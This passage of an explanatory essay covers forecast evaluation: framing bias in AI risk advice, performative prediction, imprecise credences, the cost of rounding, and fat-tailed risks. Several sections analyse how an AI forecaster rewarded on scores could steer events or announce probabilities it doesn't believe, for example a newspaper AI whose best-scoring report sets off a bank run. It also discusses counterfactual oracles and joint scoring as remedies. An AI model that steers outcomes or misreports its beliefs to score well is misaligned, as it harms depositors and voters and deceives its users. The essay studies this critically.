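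That is still a serious fault in an adviser. On average, GPT-5.4-mini put the chance of success at about 57 percent and the chance of failure at about 56 percent. A client who goes ahead whenever success is more likely than not could get opposite advice about the same plan, depending on which question she asked. Sonnet's averages were about 43 percent for success and 49 percent for failure. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as underestimating opportunities while judging risks almost correctly, but their scenarios never resolve, so nobody can tell which average is more accurate.

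Post-training lowered the skew score in all five pairs of Qwen models that Cho and Koshiyama compared, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. This made some models more consistent and others less. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to almost exactly 0, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from −12.4 to −21.4. A developer can therefore change how much the wording of a question affects a model's answers, perhaps without meaning to.

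There is much less evidence about how models weigh different mistakes. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama measured how strongly each model recommended an action and, separately, its alternative. Six of the seven had negative scores, from −13 to −69, which the researchers describe as caution. Under their formula, however, a negative score means only that the two recommendations added up to less than 100. These models tended not to recommend either option strongly, but this doesn't show that they gave more weight to a loss than to a missed opportunity.

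A more direct test would look for the probability at which a model's advice changes. A tester could give a model many cases without saying how costly each mistake would be, ask for a probability in one conversation and ask for a recommendation in another. If the model starts to recommend the precaution at a probability t, it is acting as though

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − t) / t

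A model that recommends searching ships once the chance of missile parts reaches 10 percent is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a needless search. Smolin and Wilder's experiments came close to measuring such weights, but many of their requests stated how bad each error would be or what threshold to use, so those requests tested whether models follow the weights they are given. Requests without this information would show which weights a model supplies by itself, and whether they change with the user or the wording. The estimated weights would be less reliable for a model whose stated probabilities don't match its decisions.

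The official's own threshold is 5 percent, which means she considers a miss nineteen times as bad as a needless search. If she followed the model's recommendations, she would let through every ship with a chance between 5 and 10 percent, all of which she would want to search. She would do better to ask the model for the probability and apply her own threshold.

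## When the forecast changes the outcome

Searching a ship doesn't change what it is carrying, so the official can check the model's probabilities against what her inspectors find. But if smugglers learn that the model gives high probabilities to ships from one port, they will use another, and its forecasts for the first port will become too high. A forecast is *self-defeating* if announcing it or acting on it makes it less likely to come true, and *self-fulfilling* if doing so makes it more likely. Both effects make a forecasting score harder to interpret, because the forecast has helped cause the outcome used to score it.

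### A prophecy that ruins a bank

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten others, and the bank fails. Merton adds that whoever predicted the collapse can cite it as proof that they were right from the start.

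Merton was mainly interested in racial prejudice. White union members in the US called Black workers strikebreakers and kept them out of the unions. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers had no job and no union, and could hardly refuse work from employers facing a strike. Merton writes that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries whose unions later admitted Black workers. A union member who had forecast strikebreaking would have had a good Brier score, which would have seemed to confirm his prejudice.

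Merton's term, *self-fulfilling prophecy*, covers only prophecies that are false to begin with. Researchers now use a broader term, *performative prediction*, for any prediction whose announcement or use changes the chance of the predicted event.

### Whether a public forecast can still be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy accurately in public, because people would react to the forecast and make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied that a forecast can allow for people's reaction in advance (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

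Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Voters like to back a winner, so each percentage point above 50 in a published forecast adds 0.2 points to her vote. If a pollster publishes 52, the candidate gets 52.4 and the pollster is wrong. If the pollster publishes 52.5, the candidate gets 52.5. That forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning it is correct after people have reacted to it.

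Let R(p) be the chance of an event after someone announces the probability p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. However people react, R(p) stays between 0 and 1, so its graph starts on or above the diagonal line where R(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point will be correct.

When people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast to announce. Suppose a government will rescue a bank only if the announced chance of a run is above 30 percent. The chance of a run is 5 percent with the rescue and 60 percent without it. Any forecast up to 30 percent is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high.

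*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can get around such jumps by randomising, much as an ignorant forecaster can randomise to pass a calibration test. In the example, she could announce 30 percent on 46 occasions out of 100 and 31 percent on the other 54. Runs would then happen about 30.5 percent of the time, which matches her average forecast. But a run would follow 60 percent of her "30 percent" forecasts and only 5 percent of her "31 percent" forecasts, so she would look calibrated only to an examiner who grouped the two forecasts together.

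Forecasters also need to know how people will react to their forecasts. Perdomo shows that they can learn enough about this from past forecasts and outcomes, provided people keep reacting in the same way. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a market economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

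### Why a false forecast can get the best score

Even when a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may score better by announcing a false one. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a run on a bank makes the true chance

R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The only fixed point is 50 percent. The expected Brier score for announcing p is

R(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − R(p)) × p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
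|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only correct forecast gets the highest score, which is the worst. Announcing 0 or 100 percent is wrong by ten percentage points but scores better, because it makes the outcome much easier to predict. These two forecasts also get the same score, even though the bank will probably survive if the forecast is 0 percent and fail if it is 100 percent.

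Other proper scores have the same problem. Under the log score, a forecaster's best reports would be about 4 and 96 percent, which produce true chances of about 13 and 87 percent.

An examiner could even think her good at telling weak banks from strong ones when the banks are identical. Suppose there are 100 such banks, and she announces 0 percent for half of them and 100 percent for the rest. On average, runs will hit 5 of the first 50 and 45 of the others. Under Murphy's formula, her calibration error is only 0.01 and her discrimination is 0.16, although her announcements caused the difference between the two groups.

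Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general framework for such cases. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss, such as a Brier score, from announcing p when the true chance is q. A forecast p is *performatively stable* if, for every alternative p′,

L(p, R(p)) ≤ L(p′, R(p))

In words, no other forecast would have done better in the situation that this one created. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if, for every alternative p′,

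L(p, R(p)) ≤ L(p′, R(p′))

Here each forecast is scored in the situation it would create. With a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, meaning forecasts that match the probabilities they produce. In the bank example, 50 percent is stable, while 0 and 100 percent are optimal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce the loss: *learning* to predict the world as it is, and *steering* the world toward something easier to predict. Suppose a forecaster who has been announcing a 50 percent chance of a run switches to 0. If runs still happened half the time, her expected score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.50. But her announcement makes runs rarer, which improves her score from 0.50 to 0.10, so her overall gain comes entirely from steering.

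Whether an AI system learns to steer events may depend on how its developer trains it. If the developer publishes a model's forecasts and rewards the model for their scores, training will favour forecasts that make events predictable. If the developer instead keeps refitting the model to the latest outcomes, its forecasts will tend toward a stable value. Suppose the model first forecasts a 0 percent chance of a run, and runs then happen 10 percent of the time. Refitting moves the forecast to 10 percent, runs then happen 18 percent of the time, and further refits move the forecast toward 50 percent. Each refit brings the forecast closer to the actual frequency of runs, but also makes a run more likely. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this kind of retraining converges if people react weakly enough to the forecasts and the loss function is suitable.

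Researchers disagree about such cases. Perdomo (2025) considers the stable forecast inadequate because it can have the highest possible error when a forecaster who steered the outcome would have almost none. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, object to steering because it means reporting a number that the forecaster doesn't believe. The second view is more convincing for an adviser. A depositor who hears "0 percent" needs to know whether the bank is safe, and doesn't benefit from the adviser's better score.

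### How far proper scores can push a forecaster

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards an inaccurate forecast under some reactions, even when people react mildly and there is only one fixed point (a forecast that is accurate after people react to it). If the reaction varies smoothly with the forecast but is otherwise random, the forecast that scores best is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps at the extremes of the scale.

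They also limit how false the best report can be. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the limit works out as

|p − R(p)| ≤ s × |p − 0.5|

where s is the most that the true chance can move for each point that the forecast moves. If s is 0.2, the best report can be wrong by up to ten percentage points. This can happen even when a forecast has little influence. If R(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p, the correct forecast is 12.5 percent, but the best score goes to a forecaster who announces 0, which leaves a true chance of 10 percent.

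Their own bank example has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. A newspaper's AI announces the chance of a run, and readers react according to

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

With this formula, the best expected Brier score now depends on whether the forecast makes a run likely. The best report is 100 percent, which makes a run about 95 percent likely and has an expected score of 0.054. The best report that leaves the bank fairly safe is about 3 percent, with an expected score of 0.078. An AI that only minimized its expected score would therefore choose the report that makes a run likely.

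For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that special proper scores can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, if people's reactions have a known limit. But these scores penalize some errors far more than others. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half. A model trained on such a score might hardly learn to predict events with a probability near one half.

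With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily accurate reports. In simulations with five outcomes and random reactions to the forecast, the average error under the Brier score was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The reactions were simple and invented, so the simulations show that sizeable errors are possible, but not how large they would be in practice.

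### Accurate models that harm patients

Medical models can change outcomes by influencing which treatments doctors choose. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

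Suppose half of the patients have each kind of tumour, and the proportions who survive for six months are as follows:

| Tumour | Before the model, when everyone gets treatment | After, when only patients with slow-growing tumours do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Overall survival falls from 50 to 40 percent, yet the model now seems better at predicting who will survive. Medical researchers often measure this ability, called discrimination, by the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Here that measure rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

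A calibration check would detect the change, since the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 percent chance of survival and only 20 percent survive. But if the hospital then retrained the model, it would learn to predict 20 percent and become calibrated again. The forecast would then be stable, and doctors might take it as evidence that these patients could not be helped.

In their simplified setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it changed no treatments or changed only treatments that made no difference. Perfect calibration throughout is therefore a sign that the model was useless for choosing treatments. A helpful model may also seem to get worse. If it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors prevent the attacks, many of its warnings will look like false alarms, and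 a hospital might withdraw the model.

Their evidence is mathematical and simulated, so it shows that such harm can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does. They recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The hospital cares about these outcomes, and the model's accuracy doesn't measure them.

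### Votes, markets and power

Election forecasts have some influence on voters, but its direction is uncertain. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. The effect was especially strong among those who often discussed their vote. This suggests a *bandwagon effect*, in which voters move toward the leader. But the experiment did not measure turnout, and a forecast of an easy win might also keep the leader's supporters at home.

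*Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that researchers still dispute whether early leaders usually gain or lose ground, and that the answer may depend on the country and the kind of election. A pollster who wants to publish a fixed point needs to know which way voters will move. In the earlier example, the correct forecast was 52.5 percent, but it would have been 51.7 percent if voters had moved just as strongly toward the underdog instead of the leader.

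No one seems to have measured well yet how often AI forecasts change the events they predict. The effect is probably small in tournaments, where few people act on a bot's answer. Traders already use AI on prediction markets, and their bets can move prices, but moving the price of a bet on an election does not by itself change the result. The risk would grow if many depositors asked the same system about their bank, because a single forecast could then set off a run.

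A forecaster with enough influence can also make its predictions come true on purpose. Harford worries about accurate forecasting systems in the hands of the world's most powerful companies, and quotes the author Carissa Véliz, who warns that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow "is to make them be there". In a milder case described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a video platform predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. The platform's accuracy then depends partly on its control over what people see. An excellent forecasting record is therefore weaker evidence of insight when the forecaster can influence the events it predicts, and may be a reason to examine the forecaster's power.

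### Forecasting as if nobody will read the forecast

One remedy is to remove the reward for influencing events. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions and chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains how this works. Software occasionally hides an answer from the users, at random. If the system is scored only on hidden answers and can't tell in advance which ones these will be, it does best by always predicting what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

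Suppose the chance of a run is 15 percent if nobody announces a forecast. The oracle will forecast 15 percent, and it has no incentive to exaggerate. But if the newspaper prints that number, the reaction in the main example raises the true chance to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 22 percent. The oracle's forecast was honest and correct for the situation without an announcement, but its readers are no longer in that situation.

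People want a warning to change the outcome. If the oracle puts the chance of a famine at 60 percent, and the government responds by sending enough food to prevent one, the forecast has served its purpose. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues more generally that predictions of risks should be self-defeating. Scoring the published warning against the outcome would penalise the oracle for helping to prevent the famine.

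The method has practical drawbacks. Users don't get some answers, and if the software hides only one in a hundred, testers will need a hundred times as many questions to judge the system. Depositors may also notice that the usual forecast is missing and become nervous. Even when a forecast is hidden, the system still has some influence on the outcome if people are reacting to last week's published forecast.

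Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can transmit only a small amount of information. This makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people through clever wording. It wouldn't help the bank, though, because a choice between "0 percent" and "100 percent" is enough to determine whether the bank survives.

Testers can apply the same idea more simply by scoring only forecasts kept sealed until the question resolves. This suits a tournament, but it measures only how accurately a system predicts events it doesn't influence. A system could do well on sealed forecasts and still steer events once people rely on it. The method also fails if an official sees a forecast early and acts on it.

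*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring published forecasts through competition, with each forecaster's score being only the difference between their accuracy and a rival's. Making an event more predictable helps both forecasters, so neither gains by it. Suppose depositors in the main bank example react to the average of two forecasts. If one forecaster says 50 percent and the other tries to steer the outcome by saying 0, the average is 25 percent and the true chance of a run is 30 percent. The expected Brier scores are 0.25 for the first and 0.30 for the second, so the second loses. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves a related result for forecasts that guide a decision, and reports that the method worked on models in a toy environment. But competition only makes the forecasts honest, so if both forecasters say 50 percent, the bank still has an even chance of a run.

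### Choosing which forecast comes true

A forecaster could report the chance of a run after each possible announcement, called the response curve, instead of a single number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows how to extend ordinary proper scores to such forecasts. Suppose a bank regulator received the curve 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the announced chance of a run. The regulator would see that announcing 50 percent is accurate because it leads to a 50 percent chance of a run, and that falsely announcing 0 would reduce the chance to 10 percent.

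The curve is hard to check because each occasion shows only what happens after the announcement the regulator made. The curve may also change as people learn. If the regulator announces "0 percent" for every bank and one in ten has a run, depositors will stop believing the announcements, and the false forecast that protected the banks at first might no longer reassure anyone.

When there are several fixed points, the regulator doesn't have to lie. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would prove correct once announced. Someone still has to choose among them, and leaving the choice to training can mean leaving it to chance. In this example, a model that keeps refitting itself to the latest outcomes will end up at 10 percent if its first forecast is below 60 and at 90 percent if it is above 60, so the bank's survival would depend on where the model happened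 to start.

Accuracy can't settle the choice either. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are both perfectly calibrated and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09. Choosing 10 percent requires a judgment that it is better for the bank to survive. Few people would dispute that judgment if the bank is sound. But if it has been hiding large losses, an early run might hurt today's depositors but stop the bank from taking new depositors' savings. The forecaster can predict who would lose in each case, but deciding whose losses matter more is a value judgment.

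The choice is even more contentious in an election. Suppose voters follow forecasts so closely that either "55 percent for A" or "55 percent for B" would come true if published. A company that published either forecast would have a perfect record, but it would also have chosen the winner. It should at least disclose that either forecast would come true, so that voters or an election authority can decide how to respond.

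The regulator might decide that nobody should publish a forecast, because silence can be safest even when only one correct forecast exists. In the main bank example, the only honest announcement leads to a 50 percent chance of a run, compared with 15 percent if nobody says anything. But silence deprives depositors of a warning that some of them would want, so the regulator has to weigh their right to know against the bank's survival.

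## Whether one precise probability is the right answer

The regulator could at least work with numbers, such as a 15 percent chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. For many questions the evidence is too thin to support any particular number, but forecasters in tournaments have to give one anyway. A forecaster who has studied a question for months and one who knows nothing about it may both answer "50 percent".

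### Two coins

Suppose Ann has tossed a coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. Ben has just found a coin in the street that may be bent in either direction. Both give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads. Then each coin lands heads ten times in a row. If Ann and Ben both started out thinking that every possible bias was equally likely, their new probability of heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

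This is 511/1,012, or 50.5 percent, for Ann and 11/12, or about 92 percent, for Ben. They gave the same forecast, but only Ann's was firm.

Intelligence analysts use the word "confidence" to describe how good the evidence for an estimate is, as distinct from how likely the event is. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) explains that most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads and have high confidence in that estimate. It adds that analysts often confuse the two. In a 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election, the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how good the evidence was.

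Single numbers can represent the difference between Ann and Ben, because their numbers change differently. Some philosophers think this is not enough, since Ben had no good reason to treat every bias as equally likely. They would give him an *imprecise credence*, a belief represented by a range or set of probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn with ten balls, three red and seven of unknown colours. The evidence supports nothing more exact than a 30 to 100 percent chance of drawing red. The set can also have gaps. If a factory makes only coins that land heads a quarter or three quarters of the time, someone who finds one of its coins should consider 25 and 75 percent but nothing in between.

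*Deep uncertainty* is broader and covers any situation in which the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model are unknown or disputed. Its most extreme form is *unawareness*, in which someone has not even thought of an outcome. An official in 1930 who listed the ways a future war might end would not have included an atomic bomb, so she could not have given it a range of probabilities either.

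### The case for ranges

Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) rejects imprecise credences but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54 percent, seems arbitrary, and a faster computer would not help. A range, such as 10 to 80 percent, is a tempting alternative.

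The philosopher James Joyce argues that a credence should be a range of probabilities whose width reflects how specific the evidence is. In his view, someone who adopts an exact credence on vague evidence believes more than the evidence supports. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say he moved to an imprecise model of belief in 2010.

Ranges matter most when the effects of a choice extend far into the future. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about such effects. Helping someone across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, cause or prevent a disaster, but there is no reason to expect one more than the other, so the possibilities cancel out. For other choices, people have real but conflicting reasons to expect particular long-run effects. Saving children's lives in a poor country may change its population, economy and politics in ways that could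 be good or bad, and nobody knows how to weigh the arguments. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*, and it is much less clear that the possibilities cancel out in such cases.

Suppose sanctions would do 1 unit of good in the next few years. Over the following century they would either do 100 units of good, by making the region more stable, or 100 units of harm, by making it less so. If the chance of the good outcome is p, the expected value is

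1 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 99

At 50 percent the sanctions are worth 1 unit, and at 49 percent they are worth −1. Someone whose range runs from 40 to 60 percent gets values from −19 to 21, which don't settle whether the sanctions are worthwhile. A precise credence would settle it, but the answer would depend on a difference of one percentage point that nobody could defend.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies how to reduce suffering in the long run, argued in 2025 that unawareness makes this problem pervasive. People have not thought of most of the ways their actions could affect the distant future, so their estimates of the total effects should be very imprecise. He concludes that impartial concern for everyone, including people in the distant future, gives no reason to prefer one action to another. Vasco Grilo, who posted a summary of Elga's article on the Effective Altruism Forum in July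 2026, is not worried by this argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities, which he rejects. His reply works only if Elga is right. DiGiovanni's conclusion is hard to accept, but that is no reason to think 51 percent is a better estimate than 49 percent.

### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that nobody can explain how a perfectly rational person whose credence is a range should act. He imagines someone who cares only about money and whose credence in H, the claim that it will rain tomorrow, runs from 10 to 80 percent. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that she will learn nothing about the weather in between.

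| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value if the chance of rain is p | Worth taking alone if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25p | p is below 60% |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | p is above 40% |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | always |

Anyone with a precise credence will take at least one bet, since every probability is below 60 percent or above 40 percent. But across this person's range of credences, Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. It seems she may therefore refuse A and, a moment later, refuse B too. She would then get nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed her $5. A cautious person who judges each bet by its lowest value in her range would have to refuse both.

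Defenders of ranges can reply in several ways, and Elga considers most of them. The bettor could act as though her credence were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent. That avoids the loss, but a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, which is as arbitrary as having an exact credence. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow her range to 60–80 percent, so that she takes Bet B. But then her own choices would count as evidence about the weather. Putting on a rain poncho, for example, would make her more confident of rain.

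A better reply is that she should judge the two decisions together. Before the first offer, she can see that taking both bets beats refusing both whatever the weather, so she should plan to accept at least one and keep to that plan. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who is offered Bet B after refusing Bet A. Her beliefs and her possible gains and losses from Bet B would be the same if she had never been offered Bet A. Since she cares only about money, he thinks refusing Bet B can't be irrational in one case and fine in the other.

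Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, have held that a rational person may refuse both bets because she need not use the same probability for both decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established everything his argument needs, and notes that precise credences have their own serious problems representing agnosticism.

Elga's argument is strong against anyone who makes decisions one at a time and treats every choice within the range as permissible, but it is less of a problem in practice. If someone offers the two bets as a package, every probability in the range favours taking it. A government that reviews its decisions together can avoid most such losses, though it won't always know which offers are coming. Elga also concedes that two rational people with the same evidence may have different credences, though he requires each person's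 credence to be exact. So even if he is right, the evidence does not require an AI system to answer "54 percent" about the toothpaste.

### Why a score cannot reward a justified range

A proper score gives a forecaster a reason to report her credence honestly. In 2012 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that no score of the usual kind gives her the same reason to report a range of probabilities honestly. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a slightly more general version, which covers any score that is a single number, depends only on the report and the outcome, and gives similar ranges similar scores.

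The reason is geometrical. Every report has two possible penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. For honesty to be strictly best, no report can do at least as well as another in both cases, so if two reports differ, each must do better than the other in one case. All the reports can therefore be arranged along a line, from those that do best if the event happens to those that do best if it doesn't. Single probabilities fit on a line, but a range has two ends that can move separately, so the possible ranges fill an area. Any smooth mapping of that area onto a line puts two different ranges at the same point. Those two ranges get the same penalties whatever happens, so a forecaster whose true range is one of them has no reason to report it rather than the other.

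Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler respond by requiring only that an honest report be among the best reports, even if others are equally good. Some scoring rules meet this requirement, but the two prove that, under some further plausible conditions, any such rule must give each range the same score as some single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, then "50 percent", "40 to 60 percent" and "0 to 100 percent" all have a Brier score of 0.25.

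This gives up the main practical use of a proper score, since a forecaster can misreport the width of her range without hurting her score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think the reasons for having a range concern the quality of the evidence, not accuracy. In their example, a historian knows that US President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while Bill merely assumes that every nineteenth-century president did. Bill's belief about Arthur is just as accurate as hers, but her evidence is much better.

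Joyce would rather drop the idea that a range has a single score. A range from one third to two thirds could then have a set of Brier scores, from 0.11 to 0.44 if the event happens. But a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, which lies inside that set, so a leaderboard could not rank the two.

A benchmark that accepts only single numbers hides how uncertain a forecaster is about the probability itself. Suppose a forecaster can only narrow the probability to between 10 and 80 percent, and she wants to guarantee the best expected Brier score she can across that range. She should report 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. If she reports the midpoint, 45 percent, her expected score could be as bad as 0.28. The benchmark therefore records the same answer from her as from Ann, who had tossed her coin 1,000 times.

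Checking ranges against frequencies doesn't solve the problem either. Between 20 and 30 percent of the events that a forecaster gives "20 to 30 percent" should happen, but anyone can pass this test by always saying "0 to 100 percent". An examiner also has to reward narrow ranges, and must decide how much to penalize extra width.

Researchers have recently tried to avoid this problem by tying the score to a decision. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, show that a forecaster may need to give a range when she doesn't know what losses her forecast will be used to avoid. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that decision-makers must tell forecasters how they would choose when the probabilities in a range favour different actions. An official could tell her own adviser this, but the operators of a public leaderboard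 couldn't give forecasters a single rule, because its readers would choose in different ways.

### What rounding costs

Despite the arguments for ranges, there is good evidence that exact forecasts of politics are not mostly false precision. Friedman and colleagues begin with a case in which vagueness did harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement.

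To measure what vagueness costs, they took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the forecasts into a few categories, like those that analysts express in words, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three equal categories, for example, 70 percent and 98 percent both become 83.3 percent. The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions, where an increase means that the forecasts became less accurate:

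| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven verbal categories in 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three equal categories | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two equal categories | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The average increases are much larger, reaching 562 percent when superforecasters' forecasts are rounded to two categories, but they are misleading because easy questions can produce huge percentage increases from tiny changes in score. For example, a correct forecast of 99 percent has a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding it to 92.9 percent, the midpoint of the highest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.0051, which is about fifty times as high but still excellent.

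But they don't explain the whole effect. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* reports in its published version that rounding superforecasters' probabilities between 57 and 71 percent to seven equal categories still worsened the median score by 4.1 percent. It also reports that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, or one roughly every nine percentage points. That is finer than words like "likely" allow, but much coarser than the difference between 49 and 51 percent on which the sanctions depended.

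The forecasters made these predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and the organisers had chosen questions with clear answers. The results are a strong reason to ask for numbers on such questions. They don't show that people can give meaningful numbers for the effects of sanctions over a century, where evidence is thinner and nobody has a comparable record. Reporting a range also differs from replacing a forecast with a midpoint, because a forecaster can give her best single number along with the range she thinks the evidence allows.

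### Rare events that do most of the damage

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb objects to forecasting tournaments for a different reason. He thinks that for the most dangerous risks, forecasters are answering the wrong question even if their probabilities are perfect. In one of his examples, retold by CAIA, an association of investment professionals, a trader expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. This can be sensible. If the market has a 70 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent, it will probably rise, but the average change is a fall of 2.3 percent.

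The gap between probability and damage is widest when a quantity is *fat-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but so large that they account for much of the total. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied major pandemics over about 2,500 years and found that deaths follow this pattern to an extreme degree. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula that shows why this matters. If P(x) is the chance that deaths exceed x, the expected deaths from pandemics that kill more than K people are

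K × P(K) + ∫ from K to ∞ of P(x) dx

A forecaster who is asked only whether deaths will exceed K supplies P(K), and therefore the term before the plus sign. The integral depends on how quickly the chance declines as the death toll rises. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people, and that no pandemic can kill more than 8 billion:

| How the chance declines | More than 1 million deaths | More than 10 million | More than 100 million | Expected deaths from pandemics above 1 million |
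|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 200,000 |
| Slowly | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | About 18 million |

The right answer to the yes-or-no question is 10 percent in both cases, but the expected number of deaths is about 90 times as high in one as in the other. Experience is a poor guide to which case applies. Taleb (2020) calculates that for a common fat-tailed pattern, in which 20 percent of cases account for 80 percent of the total, an estimate of the average would need about 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as one based on 30 observations from a bell curve. He concludes that people should prepare for the extremes instead of forecasting a single figure, as the Dutch do when they build dams for the highest seas rather than average ones.

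Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were not designed to measure extreme risks. IARPA chose questions about outcomes that seemed to have a 10 to 90 percent chance, because those questions show who forecasts well. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested where the benefit runs out. They also agree that extreme risks call for forecasts of the whole distribution, with scoring that heavily penalises dismissing a small probability.

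But they argue that Taleb needs probabilities too. Preparing for disasters is expensive, and people can tell a worst-case story about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Someone has to decide which stories are too improbable to act on. Taleb says that if he is unsure about a pilot's skill, he gets off the plane. He must have some idea of how much doubt is too much, or he would never fly.

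Taleb and colleagues ask in return whether it could ever matter that a forecaster had refined the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent. It could matter to an official who would act only if the chance were above 16 percent, but few officials know their thresholds that exactly. Tetlock and colleagues give a better example, in which early warnings in autumn 2019 raise a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 percent. That change could justify buying masks and tests, even if nobody could estimate the expected number of deaths.

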